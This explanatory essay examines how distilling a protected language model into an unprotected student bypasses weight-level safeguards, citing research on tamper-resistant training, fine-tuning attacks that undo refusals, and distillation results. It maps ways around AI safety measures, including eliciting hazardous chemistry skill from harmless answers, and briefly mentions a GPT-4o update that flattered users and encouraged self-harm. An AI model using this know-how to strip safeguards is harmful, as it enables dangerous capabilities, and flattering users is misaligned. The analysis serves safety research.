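# Distillation from protected AI models as a way around safeguards on their weights

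## Safeguards on model weights, and why distillation does not touch them

A large language model runs on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets in training. Developers also use training to build protections into the weights. They teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, or try to remove dangerous knowledge from it, and some try to make these protections survive retraining by somebody else. Distillation bypasses all these protections by collecting the answers of one model, the teacher, and training a second model, the student, on them. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, described it as simply prompting one model for outputs that can serve as training data for another. People usually distill models to save money. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) explains that a smaller model can perform well without the computing cost of training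 from scratch.

Suppose a developer is about to publish a model with substantial knowledge of biology and chemistry, and wants to prevent anyone from turning it into an assistant for weapons work. The developer hardens the model until several hundred rounds of retraining on hazardous text make it no more useful for that work. An adversary then asks the hardened model thousands of ordinary science questions, which it answers, and trains a different, unhardened model on the answers, without modifying the hardened weights.

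In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) collected harmless chemistry answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and trained openly available models on them. On a set of hazardous chemistry tasks, one of these models, Llama 3.3 70B, closed about 39% of the gap between its original score and the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without its safeguards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet relied on refusals and filters, and had no special hardening against retraining. But the method would run the same way against a hardened model, as long as that model still answered permitted questions well.

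### Hosted models, released models and three ways to get at a capability

Users reach a hosted model only through the servers of its developer or a partner, so the developer can read requests, filter answers, close accounts and withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of a released model and run them without going through those servers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of the hosted model GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, a released model with more than three million downloads a month.

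Releasing a model's weights also removes most of the usual protections. A developer can ship a content filter with the weights, but the user can delete it. Moderation, monitoring and access control all depend on a server that the developer runs, and Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, conclude that safeguards tied to the weights are among the few that remain. Users can attack these safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model on the developer's own servers, and Qi and colleagues point to earlier work in which researchers removed safeguards that way. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) leaves out this case when it treats changes to the weights as a threat to released models only, on the grounds that users of a hosted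 model cannot reach its weights.

Distillation differs from both fine-tuning the protected model and stealing it. A thief who copies the weights of a hosted model gets its full capability, along with whatever safeguards its developer trained into it. Like someone who downloaded a released model, he then has to overcome those safeguards by fine-tuning. The distiller gets no weights and ends up with an imperfect copy of some of the teacher's skills, in a model that he controls from the start. Policy writers also distinguish distillation from theft. The think tank CNAS (2026) lists it separately from industrial espionage, and Toner reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic treated the distillation they detected as a breach of their terms of service, which is a matter of contract.

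Distillation has legitimate uses. Developers use it to make small, cheap versions of their own flagship models, and some sell tools for it. Distillation is called "adversarial" when the teacher model's developer has not authorised it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a malicious actor may use it to copy a model's core capabilities without its safety measures.

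### Three kinds of weight safeguard

The standard safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on examples of declining harmful requests. This suppresses a capability without removing it. Qi and colleagues cite several studies in which a few steps of fine-tuning undid the refusals (a step is one update of the weights on a small batch of examples). That is too little training to teach a model a science, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights.

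A second family of methods is meant to remove the capability. In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model further so that text from a hazardous field no longer produces coherent internal representations. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead uses data filtering, which keeps hazardous text out of the original training data so that the model never learns it.

It is hard to test whether a method has removed knowledge from a model or only hidden it. Qi and colleagues examined a model that had supposedly unlearned hazardous biology. It scored about 25% on the standard multiple-choice test, no better than guessing. When they put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45%, without any retraining. The model's developers traced the problem to contaminated training data and released a second version that no longer showed this increase. Still,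 many methods described as removal turn out to only suppress knowledge more deeply, and a low test score is not enough to tell which a developer has achieved.

Tamper-resistant training can be added to either refusal training or unlearning. It is meant to keep the model's dangerous capability suppressed when someone fine-tunes the weights.

### How tamper-resistant training works, and how well it holds

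The best-known method is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The idea is to rehearse the attack during training. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard. Then, in each round, the training program plays the adversary on a copy of the current weights and fine-tunes it for 64 steps on hazardous text. It checks how well the attacked copy now handles such text. Finally it adjusts the original weights, the ones from before the attack, in the direction that would have left the attacked copy worse off. For hazardous knowledge the experiments ran 750 of these rounds. In symbols, with θ for the weights, the training looks for

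$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term is small when the model still lacks the restricted knowledge after an average attack, and the second is small when the model keeps its ordinary abilities. The two λ's set how much each term counts.

The choice of the first term mattered a good deal. An earlier approach tried to make the attacker's training error as large as possible. Tamirisa and colleagues found that with this approach the error spiked in the first few steps of an attack and then fell, so an attacker who kept training succeeded. Making the attacked copy as uncertain as possible about the next word worked better, and the effect lasted throughout the simulated attack.

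TAR appeared to resist fine-tuning well. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small released model from Meta, originally scored 70.5% on a test of biosecurity knowledge in which guessing gives 25%. Four other knowledge-removal methods let the score climb back to between 61% and 66%, averaged over 26 different fine-tuning attacks. With TAR, the average was 35.2%. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7%.

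Qi and colleagues later repeated three of the original attacks on the published TAR model, running each five times and changing only the random seed. For each attack, the best of the five runs brought the biosecurity score above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score. The best run matters because an adversary needs only one to succeed. They also found damage that the first evaluation had missed, including a fall from 74.4% to 4.8% on a test of grade-school mathematics. In the version of the paper that Qi and colleagues examined, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, which they reduced to hundreds in the revised text.

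Defences against fine-tuning still last roughly hundreds of steps. Casper and colleagues observe that developers often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning examples or more, while outside testers defeat the defences in several hundred steps at most and undo ordinary unlearning within dozens. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 released models against nine kinds of attack, tuning each attack to each model. It scored harmful compliance from 0 to 1 and counted only attacks that reduced the model's general ability by no more than a tenth. The attacks pushed every model's score above 0.74. The TAR model's worst score was 0.12 lower than its unprotected counterpart's, but its general ability was already badly reduced before any attack, at about 0.18 on a benchmark where the unprotected model gets 0.45.

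That benchmark covers safeguards that train a model to refuse, but not those that rely on the model lacking harmful knowledge. Most of the models in it are small, though a few trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters went no better. Filtering the training data has worked better, but Casper and colleagues note that even when an attack on a filtered model needs thousands of steps, it may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Current tamper resistance makes harmful fine-tuning somewhat more expensive.

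### Why hardening one model does not bind another

Even a perfect version of TAR would not make distillation any harder. Everything in the formula above is a function of θ, and the simulated attacks start from the protected weights. The training therefore makes it hard for an adversary to get a useful model by fine-tuning those weights. In distillation, the adversary instead updates the weights of a separate student model, and the teacher only supplies text.

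Tamirisa and colleagues assume that the adversary will not spend a large fraction of what it cost to train the model, because someone with that much computing power could train his own model without safeguards. This assumption is reasonable if the alternative is training from scratch. But a distiller can download a different model that somebody else has already paid to train, and fine-tune that. Getting a model without safeguards this way costs about as much as the attack that TAR was meant to resist.

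Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) also give more direct evidence, in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, that a model's resistance to tampering need not show in its answers. They took a model from *Deep Ignorance* that was trained on unfiltered data and rescaled some of its weights so that the changes cancel out. In exact arithmetic, the rescaled model gives the same output as the original for every input. Yet when they fine-tuned both on hazardous biology questions, the original took 125 updates to reach a given score and the rescaled one took 225 (medians over three runs). A student trained on the answers of either model would see the same data, so that data could not pass on the resistance.

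Safeguards on model weights do apply if the adversary picks a hardened model as his student, because he is then fine-tuning protected weights. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) addresses roughly this situation. It examines whether a developer can release a model that fails to pick up a designated capability later, even from clean data that it has never seen. Such a safeguard could matter a great deal if every capable released model had it, but at present the adversary has many other models to choose from. Casper and colleagues count thousands of released text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.

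They also list distillation among the attacks that researchers have yet to study adversarially alongside tamper-resistant training. The claim that hardening a model does not restrict a student distilled from it therefore rests on how distillation works. No one has published a direct test, though it would be surprising if one contradicted the claim.

### What the answers carry

A weight safeguard can still affect a student, but only by changing the teacher's outputs, because the student learns from the teacher only through them. The difference between suppressing a capability and removing it therefore matters for how the safeguard changes those outputs.

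When refusals suppress a capability, a student trained on the teacher's answers to dangerous questions sees only refusals and learns nothing dangerous from them. But the knowledge is still in the teacher's weights, and would enter the training data whenever the refusals failed. If the developer has really removed the capability, no answer contains it. Removal therefore gives some protection against distillation that tamper resistance alone does not. Rosati and colleagues show that removing information does not guarantee slow relearning, which is a problem for a developer worried about fine-tuning of the protected model. Relearning speed does not affect distillation, because the student is trained only on the answers the teacher can give now.

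The harder case is a dangerous capability that lies close to a subject the teacher is still allowed to answer questions about. As CNAS points out, a distiller can target particular skills by choosing which questions to ask. Kaunismaa and colleagues asked only for harmless chemistry, but the student improved at hazardous chemistry. It improved much less when they used answers from general science or engineering, so closeness to the dangerous field matters. A teacher that had lost all knowledge of weapons but was still good at chemistry could presumably have supplied much the same training data.

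A developer could also block this route by making the teacher bad at the neighbouring subject. The second version of the TAR biology model nearly did this by accident. Qi and colleagues asked it a hundred harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and often got nonsense back. Neither a student model nor a person who downloaded the model to learn biology would learn much from such a teacher.

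## How a student model learns from a teacher's outputs

How much a student can learn from a teacher depends on which of the teacher's outputs the distiller can see. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token from them. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can record all these probabilities, but someone who uses it over the internet usually sees only the text.

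### Full probabilities

The best-known form of distillation trains the student on the teacher's output probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean wanted to compress large image and speech classifiers into small ones, and noted in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) that a network's probabilities for wrong answers are also informative. A good classifier shown a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but gives "carrot" a far smaller one. A student that learns these proportions learns which things resemble each other, information that the correct label alone does not contain.

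Many of these probabilities are so close to zero that they barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore flatten them with a "temperature" T. If the teacher gives option i the score v, its probability becomes

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{\exp(v_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j/T)}$$

Suppose a teacher gives three possible next words the scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, which gives the ordinary probabilities, the words have probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. At temperature 2 these become about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so the less likely words count for more. One sampled text would contain only one of the three words at that position, most often the first.

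The student trains on a weighted sum of two losses. With q for the student's probabilities, y for the correct answer and w for the weight, it is

$$L = w\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i^{(T)} \log q_i^{(T)}\Big) + (1-w)\big(-\log q_y^{(1)}\big)$$

The first part is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The second part is small when the student gives the correct answer a high probability. Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results by giving the second part much less weight than the first. Raising the temperature T shrinks the corrections from the first part in proportion to 1/T², and the factor T² cancels this out.

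Suppose the student starts by giving each of the three words a probability of one third. Training on the teacher's probabilities raises the first word's score a lot, lowers the second's slightly and lowers the third's more. Training on one sampled text, in which the first word came up, lowers the second and third words' scores equally, even though the teacher assigns the second almost three times the probability of the third.

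Probabilities can even carry information about things that the training examples leave out. Hinton and colleagues trained a student to read handwritten digits after removing every 3 from its training images. The student still saw the probability that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. One number in the student made it too reluctant to answer "3". After the researchers adjusted that number, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. They chose the adjustment by looking at the test results, which inflates the figure slightly. Digits are also far simpler than language, but the result suggests that leaving a topic out of the questions may not stop a student that trains on full probabilities from learning about it.

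For a language model, the distiller applies the first part of the loss at every position in a text. This requires the teacher and student to have the same vocabulary, because otherwise their probabilities refer to different tokens.

### Text alone

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, showed that a student can learn from the teacher's finished text. They worked on machine translation. Ideally, the student would match the teacher's probability p(y | x) for every possible translation y of a sentence x:

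$$L = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\log q(y \mid x)$$

The number of possible translations grows exponentially with length, so nobody can compute this sum. Kim and Rush replaced it with one translation ŷ, the most probable one that a search through the teacher's probabilities turned up:

$$L \approx -\log q(\hat{y} \mid x) = -\sum_t \log q(\hat{y}_t \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})$$

At each position t, the student is given the original sentence and the teacher's translation so far, and predicts the next token. The loss at that position is about 0.11 if the student gave the right token a probability of 0.9, and about 1.61 if it gave it 0.2. A user of a hosted model cannot run the search, but can use an ordinary sampled answer instead. The procedure is then plain fine-tuning on model-generated text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reaches the same result starting from the distillation loss. When only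 the sampled token is visible, the teacher's probabilities in that loss become 1 for that token and 0 for all others.

Kim and Rush found that students trained on single translations from a teacher did better than students trained on its word-by-word probabilities when translating English to German, and about as well from Thai to English. Yet a single translation can represent very little of the teacher's distribution. For German to English, one translation from a simple version of their search held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. These were small translation models, so the comparison may not hold for current systems.

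*On-Policy Distillation*, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, points out that sampled text also reflects the teacher's probabilities if there is enough of it. A distiller who asked for the next word in the example a thousand times would get the first word about 665 times. Hiding the probabilities therefore makes distillation less efficient, but it does not prevent a student from learning what the teacher knows. Distilling from text also works between models with different vocabularies, so a distiller has more student models to choose from. Kaunismaa and colleagues distilled from text in their chemistry experiment.

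### Reasoning traces

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. The student trains on traces with the same loss function as on any other text, but they make its task easier. If the data contain only a hard mathematics problem and its answer, the student has to learn to produce the answer without intermediate steps or memorise the pair. With the trace, it can learn to predict each step from the ones before, and later write such steps for new problems.

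*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) notes that training on a teacher's reasoning traces can improve a student substantially with a fraction of the computation needed to build a similar model from scratch. The paper expects this to give developers a reason to hide or summarise the traces. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter student on 400,000 problems from a public collection, with reasoning responses from QwQ-32B, a released model. The student then solved 60% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics contest.

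### The teacher as grader

A teacher can also judge the student's work. In reinforcement learning, the student writes attempts at a task, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose the student answers a question four times and the teacher gives the answers 8, 5, 5 and 2 points. A common method compares each score with the average, here 5. It makes the tokens of the first answer more probable and those of the last less probable, and makes no adjustment for the other two. The student then writes new attempts. This training uses the teacher's scores but not text written by the teacher.

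Some evidence suggests that developers already use other companies' models this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek ran a campaign of more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude, including grading tasks in which Claude supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning.

A score contains little information, and no more for a long attempt than for a short one. As Thinking Machines Lab explains, a student that gets a low score learns that its answer was wrong, but not whether it misunderstood the question or made an arithmetic error.

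The grader does not have to reveal any token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) compared two ways of getting a graded judgement from OpenAI's models. One calculates it from the probabilities of the tokens in the model's rating, and the other asks the model to state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. With a carefully written prompt, the stated scores from the newer models held up better on tasks where human raters disagree, although older advice favoured the probabilities. The experiments did not involve distillation, but they suggest that a model can still give useful grades after its developer withdraws token probabilities.

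### On-policy distillation

A strong teacher rarely makes the student's mistakes, so its texts contain few examples of how to continue after one. When a student trained on those texts makes a mistake, it must continue from text unlike its training data, which makes further mistakes more likely. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, cite a worst-case result from earlier work on imitation in which the total effect of small errors can grow with the square of the task's length, so that doubling the length of a text quadruples the effect.

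In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores every token of it. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, compare the full probabilities of the two models at each position of the student's text. Thinking Machines Lab uses a simpler version that needs only the probabilities of the token that the student actually wrote. The penalty for that token is

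$$\log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In the earlier three-word example, the teacher's probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose a student gives the same words 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. If the student writes the third word, the penalty is log(0.5/0.09), or about 1.7, and training makes that word less likely. If it writes the first word, the penalty is about −0.8, which acts as a reward. The average penalty over the student's own choices is about 0.58, and this average reaches zero only when the two sets of probabilities match.

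Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. A small student model treated it as an arithmetic problem and got it wrong. Scoring the student's response with the teacher's probabilities penalised the tokens that began the misleading lines of reasoning, but hardly penalised the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the preceding text. A grader that marked only the final answer would not have shown which tokens led to the mistake.

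The method also saves computation. Thinking Machines Lab used it to raise its student's contest score from 60% to 70% with an estimated 9 to 30 times less computation than further fine-tuning on a teacher's texts would have taken. The estimate is rough because the lab extrapolated from a trend instead of running that fine-tuning.

On-policy distillation in this form needs the teacher's probabilities for a text that the teacher did not write. Several groups have looked for substitutes that need only text. Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, collected answers to 200,000 prompts from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat and trained a second network, a discriminator, to tell them from the student's answers. With D for the discriminator's score and σ for a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the discriminator minimises

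$$-\log \sigma\big(D(\text{teacher's answer}) - D(\text{student's answer})\big)$$

The student then trains by reinforcement learning, with the discriminator's score for its answer, D(student's answer), as the reward. The discriminator keeps training on the student's latest answers as the student improves. When Ye and colleagues froze the discriminator instead, the student learned within about 300 steps to earn high rewards with extremely long answers that no longer resembled the teacher's. When the discriminator kept updating, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. Students that were only fine-tuned copied more of the teacher's short phrases but scored lower on quality.

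Other substitutes are simpler. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) mentions methods that ask the teacher for scores in words, or that write a rubric for each prompt. *SODA* (2026) drops the discriminator and contrasts the teacher's answers with a single batch of answers the student wrote before training. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), which deals with models that operate websites, has the teacher rewrite whole responses. All of these methods recover some of the benefits of on-policy distillation without the teacher's probability for each token.

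### What a hosted model permits

The five forms differ in the access that they need:

| What the student learns from | Hosted teacher | Released teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | No, at most those of a few tokens per position | Yes |
| Text of answers | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning traces | Only where the developer shows them | Yes, if the model writes them |
| Grades for the student's attempts | Yes | Yes |
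| Probabilities for the student's own text | Generally no, but text-based substitutes exist | Yes |

Some hosted models return probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried every model endpoint on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned probabilities, for 5, 8 or 20 tokens per position depending on the provider. These cover only the most likely tokens in a vocabulary of many thousands.

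Access to the leading models' token probabilities is more limited. Hsiao reports that Claude has never returned them, and that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did but Gemini 3.1 Pro does not. Several OpenAI models still return them, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. But in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user posted an error message indicating that reasoning models do not support the feature, so availability may depend on the model or its settings.

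The developer of a hosted model can therefore withhold the richest signals, but it must still provide the text its customers pay for, which is enough for fine-tuning and grading. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't withhold any of these signals, even if it has hardened the weights against fine-tuning. A distiller can run the model unchanged and record every probability, including those for the student's own attempts. In this respect, a hardened released model is a more convenient teacher than a hosted one, at least for a student with the same vocabulary.

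### Why the student's starting point matters most for cost

All of these experiments on language models began with a student that could already write competently. A common rule of thumb for the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where N is the number of parameters (the weights) and D the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the weights.

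Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter student on 10 million tokens of a teacher's answers takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. Training the same model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴, or 1.5 million times as many. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would need about three hours for the first job and 500 years for the second. The ratio depends only on the amount of text, so it is the same for a model of any size.

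Training on long reasoning traces takes far more than ten million tokens. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that training its 8-billion-parameter student on 400,000 reasoning examples took 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations, about 90 times the figure for the much larger 70-billion-parameter student. By the same rule, training an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would take about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, or some 1,900 times more than training on the reasoning examples. The teacher used an estimated 8.5 × 10²⁰ operations to produce the examples, more than the student used to learn from them. A distiller who uses a hosted teacher pays for this computation through the price of each answer.

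He could not realistically get around this by having the teacher write all the training text for an untrained student. At 1,000 tokens per answer, 15 trillion tokens would take 15 billion answers, roughly 900 times the approximately 16 million exchanges Anthropic counted in the three campaigns it reported, including DeepSeek's. An untrained student might need less text, since a teacher's answers are cleaner than the open internet, but it would still have to learn grammar, general knowledge and everything else from those answers.

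Grading and on-policy distillation are even less useful for a student with random weights. It would write gibberish, and if every attempt gets the lowest mark, there is nothing to reinforce. Agarwal and colleagues explicitly assume a student that can already produce text of adequate quality. Even a competent student can be too weak in a particular field. Song and Zheng explain that training that scores only the tokens the student wrote does little to directly reinforce a good token to which the student assigns almost no probability. Thinking Machines Lab therefore fine-tunes its students on text first, which can teach them tokens they would never have produced. Ye and colleagues also begin with a round of ordinary fine-tuning.

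The cheap route therefore depends on the adversary already having access to a capable pretrained model that has no safeguards, or has safeguards he can easily remove. Otherwise, he would have to pay to train a model from scratch, and Tamirisa and colleagues counted on that cost to deter him.

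## How close a student comes to its teacher

In the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, several groups fine-tuned small released models on its answers and announced that they had almost caught up. The makers of Vicuna, one such student, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) examined such claims and found that the students had mainly learned to sound like ChatGPT. Students trained since 2025 have come much closer to their teachers, at least in mathematics and programming, and the 2023 experiments partly explain why.

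### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

Gudibande and colleagues gathered about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset and 10,000 examples from public chat servers. They fine-tuned three students, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion), on up to 150 million tokens of this material. About 70 paid raters then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

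On standard benchmarks, the same students did no better than before training, and sometimes worse. On Natural Questions, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20% before training and 15% afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Training on more of ChatGPT's answers did not help, but starting from a larger base model did.

The raters had responded to the style of the answers. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the LLaMA model also did so 13% of the time before distillation and 81% after, about as often as ChatGPT did on a second try. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, the student gave an overview, a neat list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but got the substance completely wrong, which a rater who did not know the subject could easily miss.

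In a second, more successful experiment, Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and trained the student only on those. The 13-billion-parameter student's score rose from 20% to 27%, closing about 64% of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT. Researchers call this share the performance gap recovered. The experiment that failed had tried to copy everything ChatGPT could do from a mixed set of conversations perhaps a thousandth the size of a pretraining dataset.

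### The reasoning students of 2025

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, January 2025) describes a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained largely by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also used the model as a teacher, fine-tuning six released models from the Qwen and Llama families on 800,000 samples. The students received no reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of problems that several of the students each solved, usually in a single attempt.

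| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
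| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

AIME is a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, MATH-500 is a set of competition problems of varying difficulty, GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming-contest tasks. The smallest student beat GPT-4o, then one of the best hosted models, on both mathematics tests but did much worse on science and programming.

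The second-to-last row comes from an experiment in which DeepSeek tested whether the teacher was needed. It trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems. The resulting model scored lower than the distilled student on all four tests, and almost 26 points lower on AIME. DeepSeek's early attempts with smaller models had gone worse. Their answers became repetitive as they grew longer, and their contest scores hardly improved. In reinforcement learning, a model has to find good solutions by trial and error, whereas a distilled student is trained on solutions the teacher has already found. The comparison covers only one company's training method and leaves out the cost of building the teacher, though an adversarial distiller does not pay that cost.

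Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues then showed in *s1* (2025) that such a student might need very little text. They collected 59,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and kept 1,000 that were hard, varied and cleanly formatted. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on those 1,000 took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The student's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the researchers also made it reason longer before answering. The teacher scored 60.0% in their tests.

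The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Training on all 59,000 raised the student's score to 53.3%, but it gave no clear advantage on any test and took more than fifty times the computation. With 1,000 random examples the student scored only 36.7%, and with 1,000 chosen purely for variety it scored 26.7%, the same as before training. Hu, Lu and colleagues, in *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, likewise report a notable gain from fewer than 920 examples. More data may still help when the teacher is stronger, since DeepSeek's student of the same size scored 72.6% after training on 800 times as many examples. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could have produced that score.

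Unlike the students of 2023, the newer ones were trained on full reasoning traces instead of finished answers, started from much better base models, and were given questions mostly from the fields in which they were later tested. The experiments do not show how much each change contributed. Gudibande and colleagues had already found that the base model and the choice of questions matter, so the new results count more against their pessimism about distillation than against their data.

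### A scaling law for distillation

It seems natural that a better teacher should produce a better student. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, found that this holds only up to a point. They trained students from scratch on teachers' full probabilities, with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens of text. They measured each model by its loss on ordinary text, where lower is better. The student's loss follows

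$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\Big(\frac{L_T}{d_1\,\tilde{L}_S}\Big)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S is the number of parameters in the student, and D_S is the number of tokens it trains on. L̃_S is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same amount of text. The other symbols are positive constants fitted to the experiments. The teacher's size and training data do not appear because, in the experiments, they affected the student's loss only through L_T. The fitted law predicted losses to within about 1%.

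The terms after L_T measure how far the student falls short of imitating its teacher. This shortfall shrinks as the student grows or trains on more text, but it widens as the teacher improves, because a better teacher's probabilities are harder to reproduce. In an invented example, three teachers have losses of 2.6, 2.4 and 2.2, and their students' shortfalls are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The students' losses are then 2.7, 2.6 and 2.7, so the best teacher produces a worse student than the middle one. Researchers call this effect the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues trace it to the difference in learning ability between the two models, which depends only partly on size. A larger student can make use of a better teacher before the effect sets in.

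A developer can also use the law to decide whether to distill. Ordinary training always catches up with distillation given enough text or computing power, because its result does not depend on how well the student copies a teacher. Below a threshold of text or computing power that rises with the student's size, distillation is more efficient, provided that the teacher already exists or will have other uses. A developer who would have to train a teacher for just one student does better to train the student directly.

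An adversary who distills another company's model has the existing teacher that makes distillation worthwhile, but rarely has the rest of the experimental setting. He usually sees text instead of full probabilities and starts from an already trained student, so the law's numbers do not apply to him directly. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) makes the same reservation about applying results from probabilities to reasoning text. It notes that other groups have still observed a capacity gap with reasoning text, but questions whether the usual tests show how much the gap matters in practice.

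Style seems to be part of the difficulty. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* reports that small models sometimes learned mathematics less well from a stronger model's polished solutions than from their own, because the polished style was harder to learn. *TeacherGRPO* (2026) proposes retraining the teacher to write more like the student. This requires access to the teacher's weights, so it would work with a released teacher but not with a hosted one that can only be queried.

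Even a tiny student can sometimes learn well from a strong teacher. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), students with under a billion parameters learned to write structured summaries from one of two teachers of equal size. The teacher that reasons before answering scored 88.6 on a checklist, and the other scored 68.8. Their students scored 75.1 and 56.9, a difference almost as large as the one between the teachers. The weaker teacher's student did no better than an untrained model. The capacity gap therefore gives little protection to a developer with a very strong model. A distiller can train a larger student, or try several teachers and keep whichever works best.

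### Skill or style

Gudibande and colleagues showed that student models can copy a teacher's style without acquiring its knowledge. Distilled models later began to solve contest problems, which raised the question of whether they had learned to reason or only to write text that looks like reasoning.

Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, argue that much of what students gain from reasoning traces comes from the traces' style. They identified wording and structure typical of successful traces and built a synthetic dataset that reproduces those patterns. Students trained on it performed comparably to students trained on real traces. According to the paper, this held even when some of the patterns led to wrong answers. The s1 data also support this view. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct, yet training on them nearly doubled the student's contest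 score.

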